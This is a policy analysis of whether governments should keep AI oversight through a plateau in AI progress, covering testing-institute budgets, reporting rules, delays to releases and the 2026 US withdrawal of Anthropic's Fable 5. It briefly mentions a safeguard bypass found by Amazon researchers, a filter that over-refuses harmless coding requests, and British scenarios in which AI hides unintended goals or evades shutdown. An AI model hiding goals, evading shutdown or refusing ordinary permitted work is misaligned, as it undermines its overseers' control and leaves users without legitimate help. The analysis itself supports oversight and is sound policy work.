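A government that dismantles oversight can lose its expert staff, its secure channels to AI companies, its tests, its legal powers and its continuous data record. Winter and Bullock consider staff the most important, and both the EU and the US already struggle to hire enough of them. Companies can pay many times a government salary, and US hiring rules make recruitment slow. The main US testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), opened in November 2023. More than two years later, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that CAISI was looking for AI experts as it took on more work.

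Britain moved faster because it committed more money at the start. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, writes that the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in early 2023. By November it had made the taskforce a permanent institute. A rich country that treats the matter as urgent can therefore assemble a team within a year. A second attempt might be harder, since experts who lost their jobs in earlier cuts have good reason to refuse a new offer.

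Secure channels also take time to build, because companies have to trust officials with unreleased models and trade secrets. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the company's testing work with the US government to nearly two years before June 2026, which suggests the first channel opened within about a year of the US institute's founding. Even a working channel may reach only part of a government. According to the think tank IFP, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected partners.

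Tests are easier to preserve. IFP expects that a good set of government tests could run for many years before needing a major update. This is too optimistic for general benchmarks, which models now master within months, but more plausible for tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons. A government that closes its testing team can keep the software for very little money, but it would still lose the people who know how to get the best performance out of a model and who can read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to tell whether the model or the test caused a failure.

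### What a testing institute costs

CAISI has never had much money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, NIST. IFP counts another $5 million a year from a temporary loan, which brings the working budget to about $15 million. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical expert at roughly $350,000 a year, so CAISI could afford at most 43 experts even if it spent nothing on computing.

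IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Winter and Bullock put the British institute's funding at roughly ten times CAISI's.

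NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out the administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. But officials prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the fiscal year did not begin until October. A government that waits for its normal budget cycle can therefore lose six months before it hires anyone. It can borrow staff from other agencies in the meantime, though IFP doubts that this would be enough for even the minimal version.

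### How long laws and institutions took

| What governments built | Starting point | In operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, September 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months |
| UK institute | Funding for the taskforce, early 2023 | November 2023 | Under a year |
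| US government testing of Anthropic's models | Opening of the US institute, November 2023 | Second half of 2024 | About a year |
| US framework for reviewing new models | Executive order, June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |

AI improved rapidly while the EU was legislating. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, GPT-3 could handle tasks that take a person about nine seconds. By February 2026, six months before the Act's enforcement powers began, the best models could handle tasks of about 12 hours, 4,800 times as long. California was much quicker, with 15 months between its veto and its new law, but if the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it still grows about thirteenfold in that time.

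These times probably overstate how long rebuilding would take. Legislators who want to restore a repealed law already have its text, and companies already know how to comply with it. The EU also spent part of the five years deciding what to regulate. Kraus reports that France proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. But politics can slow rebuilding or stop it. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a federal statute that lapses may not come back for years.

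When a government starts rebuilding oversight matters as much as how fast it rebuilds. If it starts while AI is still on a plateau, it falls no further behind, because the systems it has to oversee aren't improving. If it waits until progress has clearly resumed, it falls behind both during the months it takes to detect the change and while it rebuilds.

### Whether the loss grows during a lull

Leicht gives two reasons why being unprepared could do more harm the longer progress stays slow. The first is an *overhang*, or a stock of unused resources. Chips get cheaper, and energy supplies and technical talent keep growing, even when AI isn't improving. Once developers find a better method or win back investors, they can use all of these resources at once. In Leicht's example, if companies had invented today's language models when computing was a hundred times cheaper, the models would have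 improved much faster, leaving less time to study the risks or legislate.

Leicht offers no data, but a rough calculation suggests how large the effect could be. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a two-year lull a developer can train with twice as much computing for the same money. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 34 months and about a hundred times more training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase, so it equals about five months of progress at that pace. A six-year lull, about as long as each AI winter, would equal 15 months. Leicht's hundredfold fall in cost would take about 13 years at the same doubling rate.

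A jump of five months would be unwelcome to a government that needs a year to hire testers, but it would be far from an explosion. The estimate also attributes all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to computing, so it overstates the effect of cheaper chips. But it omits better algorithms, which can also accumulate. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

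The size of the overhang depends heavily on what caused the lull. If chips or electricity are short, there is no cheap computing to accumulate. If investors leave, chips may get cheaper, but companies will also build fewer data centres. An agreed pause in training is the most likely to produce a large overhang, because companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods while they waited.

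Deep learning provides some historical support. Researchers were training neural networks suited to images by the late 1980s, but the breakthrough in image recognition came only in 2012, when a team in Toronto trained a much larger network on two graphics cards designed for video games. Cheap computing had built up in another industry, and AI researchers suddenly found a use for it. But ChatGPT didn't bring the technology to a mass audience until ten years later, so governments had plenty of time to prepare.

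Leicht's second reason is that they may not get those ten years again. Early chatbots had serious weaknesses, but these did little damage because almost nobody depended on the systems or gave them important data. If people keep adopting AI during a lull, the next generation will arrive in offices and services that already depend on the previous one. Its early faults would then affect many more people, and there would be less time to fix them.

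The evidence for this is better. In August 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, Leicht thought adoption was only then picking up pace. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, although many of them may not have used it yet. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that when Anthropic withdrew the model that day, developers found automated work stopped halfway through and companies hurried to switch to rivals. Customers who can switch models that quickly can also adopt a new and riskier one quickly.

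This happened while AI was advancing fast, so it shows that wide adoption speeds up the spread of new models, but it doesn't show that a lull makes the problem worse. People who use AI every day may also notice faults sooner. On balance, the two overhangs are a reason to expect a somewhat larger loss after a long lull. If the loss in the original decision table rose from 20 to 25, the threshold for keeping preparedness would fall from 10% to 8%.

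Leicht adds that new kinds of AI can bring new kinds of risk, so methods for making one safe may not work on the next. This weakens the case for some forms of preparation, because a government could pay for years to maintain tests that turn out to be useless. Experienced staff are a better investment because they can learn a new technology.

### The American reversal of 2026

The US government reduced its role in AI safety during 2025. It revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, abandoned a proposed reporting rule, and renamed its AI institute, giving it a mission that included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. Kraus attributed the wider retreat among democracies to the Trump administration's influence, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. Because the cause was not a slowdown, the episode isn't evidence about whether a plateau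 leads to complacency, but it can show what happens when a government that has neglected oversight suddenly wants it. Kraus had warned that leaders might end up "scrambling to act under intense time pressure", without the infrastructure or trust they needed.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. IFP judges that the federal government was "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. On 21 May President Trump refused to sign a first version of an executive order. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes his worry that it would "get in the way" of America's lead.

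Trump signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI's hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

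Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

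Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and reported that every one could produce the most worrying demonstration in Amazon's report. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but rejects harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the ban was probably an overreaction, but the company had a great deal at stake in the dispute.

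On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

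### Fast action and unpublished rules

The government moved much faster than the history of AI legislation suggests. It reportedly finished the review framework on 1 August, less than four months after the Mythos announcement, which is about the time AI's time horizon takes to double. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the executive order with creating the basic structure of a workable system but faults it for not making the system mandatory. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis for the Anthropic order plausible. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress passed the underlying law in 2018, long before anyone thought of applying it to access to an AI model.

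Legal powers written for other purposes fit the new problem badly. Taken literally, the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to fix the fault, from accessing the models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it.

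Critics objected even more to the secrecy. Four days before the ban, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The finished framework remained unpublished. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework's contents, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered.

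Conner had already made the broader case in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as optional. A president could also use secret criteria to favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and this administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

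"De facto licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI faced with GPT-5.6, because the company waited for permission before a general release. The term fits the Anthropic case less exactly, because there the government withdrew a product already on sale. Two cases in one month are thin evidence of a settled system. But a company that can't see the criteria has to act as though it needs a licence, without knowing in advance how to get one.

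The companies mostly wanted clearer rules. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for a formal review process. On the day of the ban, Anthropic had said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry now longed for Biden-style regulation.

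The loss from being unprepared therefore includes clumsy regulation as well as harm from AI. Winter and Bullock had predicted in April that governments without enough expertise might regulate too harshly once alarmed. In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and users lost a major product for 19 days while the two sides argued. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

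The episode is weak evidence that a government can rebuild from nothing. The Commerce Department already had a suitable statute, and CAISI had testers who knew Anthropic's systems. If the government had closed CAISI in 2025, it could still have sent the letter, but it would have had far more trouble deciding when to withdraw it.

### What rebuilding cannot recover

The ban also worked because Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they do this. A government that rebuilds its testing team a month after someone publishes dangerous weights can study the model but can't recall it. *The Supreme Court's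 Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have also left the federal government little legal room to regulate such models.

Dangerous knowledge is just as hard to take back once it has spread. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) warns that the ability to make biological weapons could spread unchecked if governments drop safeguards such as screening synthetic DNA orders and testing AI models for biological risks. This is a prediction about countries that deregulate to win a race, but the same danger would arise if a government dropped those safeguards because it believed AI had stopped improving.

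Gaps in the data can be partly filled. Officials can retest old models if the companies have kept them, but they can't reconstruct incidents that nobody reported or early signs of misuse that nobody investigated. Without old models to retest, a government that restarts its measurements must wait for new releases to see a trend. Under the assumptions used earlier, telling normal growth from growth at half that speed would take about ten months, during which the time horizon could grow almost sixfold.

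## What does it cost to keep safeguards if progress has truly stalled?

Testing institutes and reporting laws are cheap to keep through a plateau. Britain planned to spend £60 million a year on its institute, and the reporting rule that the United States abandoned might have cost companies about $1 million a year in total. Rules that hold back new models can cost far more while AI is improving fast, but they cost much less on a lasting plateau, when a new model is hardly better than the old one. Some safeguards would also recoup part of their cost by reducing harm from existing models, which can already help with cyberattacks.

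### Public budgets

DSIT (2025), the government department responsible for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026. Spread evenly over those four years, the extra money would bring the budget to £90 million a year, or about £1.30 per resident. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. The departmental plan is fairly reliable because it is a budget rather than an estimate, though ministers have an interest in making announcements sound large.

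The American institute's $11 million was less than 1% of its parent agency's budget in 2026. The institute has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the institute "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished tests can still help officials, but everyone else now benefits less from the spending.

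State laws cost governments even less. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The department wanted extra funding, so it had little reason to estimate low. Its figures also assumed that it would receive companies' incident reports and audit summaries, but the legislature later assigned the reports to the state's emergency office and dropped the audits. The same analysis includes $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, which is a research subsidy rather than a safeguard.

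### What companies spend on compliance

The abandoned American reporting rule, for example, would have imposed a very light burden. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it by email every quarter about very large computing clusters and any current or planned training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

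The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to answer follow-up questions within 30 days about training plans, security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that complying with the proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds. If there were five, each would spend 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the five would spend $1 million a year.

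The bureau wanted the rule, and Winter and Bullock favour reporting requirements, so both had a reason to make the burden look small. But even if the bureau's figure was ten times too low, the cost would be $10 million, or 0.01% of the annualised revenue that Benjamin Todd counted at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that a computing threshold could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. The objection about burden was weak in 2024, because the threshold was higher than the computing used for virtually every existing model. It would have become stronger as computing got cheaper, unless the bureau raised the threshold as it planned to. The objection about missing capable models is more serious, because even a rule that costs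 little is poor value if it misses the models that matter.

The proposal also let a company stop writing to the bureau after seven quarters in a row with no large training runs or new clusters to report, until it had some. Most of the cost would disappear within two years if a plateau came because developers had given up on large training runs, but developers who kept training large models without getting better results would have to keep reporting.

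The government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and cost does not seem to have been the reason. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency of reports. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

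SB 53 requires more of companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Appropriations Committee's analysis estimates the state's costs but not the companies'. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A sponsor is likely to take that view, but the law does let a company meet the reporting requirement with a system card, a technical document developers already publish with many models. Anthropic, which would have to comply, supported the bill.

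The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several trade groups still opposed the bill. The audits would probably have been the most expensive part, although Winter and Bullock expect well-designed audits to be a fairly small burden.

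Winter and Bullock think New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, mostly makes companies produce documents they were already producing. The EU's code of practice asks for considerably more detail. A company covered by all three can reuse much of its work, so adding up separate estimates for each law would overstate the total. If ten developers each employed ten people on all three laws, at $500,000 per person, together they would spend $50 million a year. This is only an illustration, but compliance would have to cost many times more to rival the cost of a long delay to new models.

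### How often regulation delays a release

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and 7% came late or not at all to the UK. That is about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the study's total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice if it was late or missing in both places.

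The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case. They attributed 56 of the 68 (82%) to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product. If regulation caused the same share of cases in both places, it delayed or blocked about 9% of all releases in the EU and 6% in the UK.

GovAI calls these attributions tentative, and its report did not go through formal peer review. The public sources may also be biased, because companies choose how to explain a late product. A company that blames regulators may win looser rules and avoids admitting that its product wasn't ready. Meta had the highest rates, with 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK.

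The differences between the EU and the UK are harder for companies to manipulate. Both have broadly the same data protection law, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. For example, ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta withheld from the EU, but not the UK, models that handle images as well as text. Meta suggested that the problem was less the law than how long EU regulators took to interpret it. If so, governments could avoid some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without removing any protection.

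GovAI's study provides very little evidence about the cost of AI safeguards, because it found that the regulation delaying models was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the rules are stalling AI adoption, but GovAI counted releases and did not measure how many people or businesses used AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, is closer to the findings, as GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model. This result only weakly suggests that AI safeguards cause little delay, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during just the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

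Europeans also rarely had to wait for the best model available, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK never did. The EU waited 71 days, or 2.4% of the eight years studied, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could build on the model as soon as Americans could. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either place. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans, who lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else in June.

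### Why delay costs less on a plateau

John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules. To do that, they need to know how much people lose from a delay, which depends on how much better the new model is than the one people already have.

Suppose that people in a country would get benefits worth B a year from AI if they always had the newest models, and that better models raise those benefits by a fraction g each year. A rule that keeps everyone d years behind then costs

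B[1 − (1 + g)^(−d)]

a year. The table shows the result when B is $10 billion.

| Yearly cost of each rule | Benefits grow 50% a year | Benefits grow 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-month delay | $330 million | $16 million |
| Three-month waiting period | $960 million | $49 million |
| Training limit that keeps models a year behind | $3.3 billion | $200 million |

The dollar figures are invented, but they illustrate how strongly the cost of a delay depends on the pace of progress. A one-month delay costs several times as much as Britain spends on its testing institute when progress is fast, but less than the institute on a plateau. The earlier decision table used the same carrying cost for both trajectories, which is reasonable for salaries and paperwork but not for delays. A waiting period costs most when progress resumes, which is also when it is most likely to prevent harm.

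The benefits of AI might keep growing even if frontier capability plateaus. The Government Office for Science expects companies to find new ways to build AI into products even if progress slows significantly. A rule that delayed those products could still hold back large benefits, so a government should consider what people would gain from them, not only benchmark scores.

Licensing can burden developers more than a fixed waiting period, because they may never get permission, and small ones may decide that applying isn't worth it. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a board to oversee frontier models and barred the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Winter and Bullock oppose licensing and bans on AI research because these measures could harm innovation.

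The cost of training limits is the hardest to estimate, because the limits can themselves cause the plateau. If a limit stops developers from training stronger models, nobody can observe how good those models would have been. An official might see that AI has stopped improving and conclude that the limit costs almost nothing, even though the limit caused the stall. The low figure in the table applies only if progress would have stalled without the limit.

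### What else the money could buy

Money and skilled people also have other uses. Britain plans to spend £60 million a year on AISI. In October the Treasury announced the same amount for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI to improve the country's defences against hackers. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. If AI progress had truly stalled, some of the people preparing to test the next generation of models could probably do more good on one of these projects.

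In America, AI testing competes with other laboratory work for funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a budget request that would give NIST's AI testing institute an extra $17 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's core laboratory funding by $115 million. The institute is too small to have caused those cuts. But the $17 million could instead reverse about 15% of them, and that might well be the better use if AI progress has stalled for good.

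Safeguards also take up legislators' limited time, and nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on it. A parliament that spends a session on the dangers of future AI has less time for fraud or discrimination involving existing systems. Writing a law takes much more of legislators' time than keeping one, so this is a stronger argument against adding safeguards than for removing existing ones.

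### What safeguards are worth against existing models

A lasting plateau would not make existing AI harmless. The Government Office for Science warns that even without dramatic improvements in capability, significant harm could come from AI-enabled cyberattacks, scientific knowledge with dangerous uses, and systems operating outside human control. In "Slow Burn", one of its two slowdown scenarios, few people adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", the other, adoption is wider and security measures are less effective. Both scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the British government, so they don't show how much its safeguards would help.

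The value of safeguards during a plateau depends on how capable AI is when progress stops. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench's cybersecurity tasks rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. If progress had stopped at 5%, a government could have closed its cybersecurity testing team at little risk. A plateau that began now would leave criminals with access to far more capable systems for as long as it lasted.

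If AI progress has stalled for good, a safeguard is worth keeping if the harm it stops existing models from causing exceeds its cost. Suppose AI-assisted crime costs Britain £5 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. An institute that tests models on a budget of £60 million a year would pay for itself by preventing 1.2% of that crime. That seems a small share, but nobody has shown that testing prevents even that much. The institute's value would also fall over time, because its testers would find fewer new problems each year in unchanging models.

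Safeguards built into companies' products would lose value for a different reason. CEPS points out that a company's restraint protects people only until freely downloadable models catch up, because anyone can then run a similar system without the safeguards. Rapid progress keeps the best private models ahead, but a plateau gives downloadable models time to catch up, so a filter that blocks hacking requests might be very useful in the first year and nearly useless by the fifth. Fixing vulnerable software and watching for disease outbreaks would still help, whichever model an attacker used.

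### What to wind down first

A government confident of a lasting plateau should first end training limits and waiting periods that exist only because the next model might be much more dangerous. If the next model is no more capable than the last, these rules prevent almost no harm, so they aren't worth keeping even if delays cause few problems on a plateau. Ending a training limit would also be a risky test of whether the plateau was real.

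The government could give a new model the full set of tests only if a short comparison showed that it did better than the previous model on tasks such as hacking or biological research. Testers would still need to check for changes that make an old ability easier to misuse, such as weaker safeguards or a large price cut. AISI could then shrink without losing all of its experienced staff. If it could do the remaining work with half of its planned budget, Britain would save £30 million a year.

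Plans for abilities that no model has, such as rapid self-improvement without human help, would be wasted if those abilities never arrived. Most of the reports that SB 53 requires on the risks of internal use would also be wasted if companies had no internal models stronger than the ones they sold. But cutting the reports would save very little, and they are one of the few ways an official might learn that progress had resumed. Dropping them would make sense only if a government were almost certain of the plateau.

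Whistleblower protections should be among the last safeguards removed. Winter and Bullock identify only a slight cost, from companies defending themselves against more frivolous lawsuits. Employees can discover serious dangers in a model that has been on sale for years, and protecting those who report them requires no new tests or product delays.

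## Which measures are worth having on either trajectory?

Government testing teams and incident-reporting duties are probably worth having whether an AI slowdown is lasting or temporary. They cost little during a plateau, help if more capable systems arrive, and give officials some of the evidence they need to tell which is happening. Licensing and limits on training compute are much harder to justify without knowing whether progress will resume.

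A *low-regret measure* is one whose regret is small on every trajectory considered. Suppose a reporting duty costs 0.1 units over two years and prevents 1 unit of harm if progress resumes, but only 0.04 if the plateau lasts. A government that keeps the duty has zero regret if progress resumes and a regret of 0.06 if the plateau lasts. Even if the duty prevents no harm, the regret can't exceed 0.1.

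A waiting period for new models is different, because the government can't judge it until it knows how dangerous the next models will be. Suppose the waiting period does 0.1 units of harm on a plateau but 1.5 if progress resumes, because people then lose more by waiting. If it prevents 1 unit of harm when progress resumes, keeping it leads to a regret of 0.5. If it prevents 4 units, dropping it leads to a regret of 2.5.

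A good measure imposes little burden if progress has stalled and does real good if it resumes. Low regret is not enough, since a harmless but useless reporting requirement would also meet that standard. The measure should also be easy to reverse, in case the estimates are wrong, and should help officials learn whether progress has resumed.

### Trying a policy against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called *robust decision making* for choices like this. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of making a forecast and then choosing the best policy for it. People may never agree on the forecast, or may accept one that proves wrong. Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different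 assumptions to find the conditions in which the policy fails, then revise the policy and test it again.

RAND used the method on a water agency in Southern California whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. It tested the plan in 200 cases and counted a failure whenever the total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. It failed only when three things happened together: rainfall declined by at least 10%, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change harmed imported supplies more than expected.

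The agency could keep the same plan but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. That alone reduced the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage at the start reduced them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Most of the improvement came from checking and responding, which is a good reason to value measures that show officials what AI is doing. But in the model, the agency was assumed to act on what it found, and governments often fail to do that.

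RAND studied whether federal terrorism insurance would save American taxpayers money. Two government bodies had estimated that it would cost them money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about Congress reversed the result. A finance ministry makes a similar mistake if it treats closing an AI testing institute as a pure saving when the government would rush to rebuild it after the first serious scare.

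Analysts using this method still have to choose which futures to include, so failure in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a 60% chance of failure. AI also has no good equivalent of the water model. Governments mostly have written scenarios, which are a much cruder way to find out where a policy fails.

### The OECD and British scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four possible futures. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 are about as capable as those of 2025. In "Progress Slows", AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it can do many professional tasks that take a month, and in "Progress Accelerates" it matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities. The paper gives no probabilities for these futures and concludes that the evidence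 cannot rule out any of them.

Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag made faster flight impractical. They also describe a partial stall, in which AI keeps improving at coding and mathematics but not at much else. An official who watched only coding tests would miss the stall in other areas.

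The paper's stall scenario is already out of date. It uses evidence up to October 2025 and assumes that AI levels off when it can complete software tasks of about four hours with a 50% success rate. According to the Government Office for Science, the best models had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out. A government should therefore test its policies against a plateau at today's level, because existing models can do more harm than the paper's scenario implies.

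None of the five British scenarios published in June 2026 is a true plateau. Even the lowest capability rating describes systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in both slowdown scenarios progress slows only after 2028. Progress continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", but far more people lose their jobs in the second. In "Take-Off", AI surpasses human experts and hides goals its developers did not intend.

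The two slowdown scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have the same capability rating, 1 out of 5, but "Slow Burn" is rated 4 for security and "Open Frontier" 2. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download nearly catch up with private ones. Criminals remove the safeguards and use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then evade shutdown. The scenario illustrates the British finding that serious harm is possible without large gains in capability, but it is not independent evidence for that finding, because its events are invented.

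Some measures are worth keeping even in the "Slow Burn" scenario. In that scenario, cuts in investment have held back safety research, and the Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough.

### Six measures compared

Neither set of scenarios rates particular policies, so the entries below are judgements. The column on open models corresponds to "Open Frontier".

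| Measure | Progress stalls | Progress slows, open models spread | Progress continues or accelerates | Easy to reverse? | Shows which case holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Cheap, with less to disclose | Weak against foreign developers | Useful | Yes | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Cheap and still useful | Useful, with gaps | Useful | Yes | Partly |
| Government evaluation capacity | Modest cost, falling value | Useful | Very useful | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Yes |
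| Security of model weights | Some cost, falling value | Little use | Very useful | Partly | No |
| Licensing | Little benefit | Weak against foreign and open models | Could stop a disaster or delay good products | Often hard | Partly |
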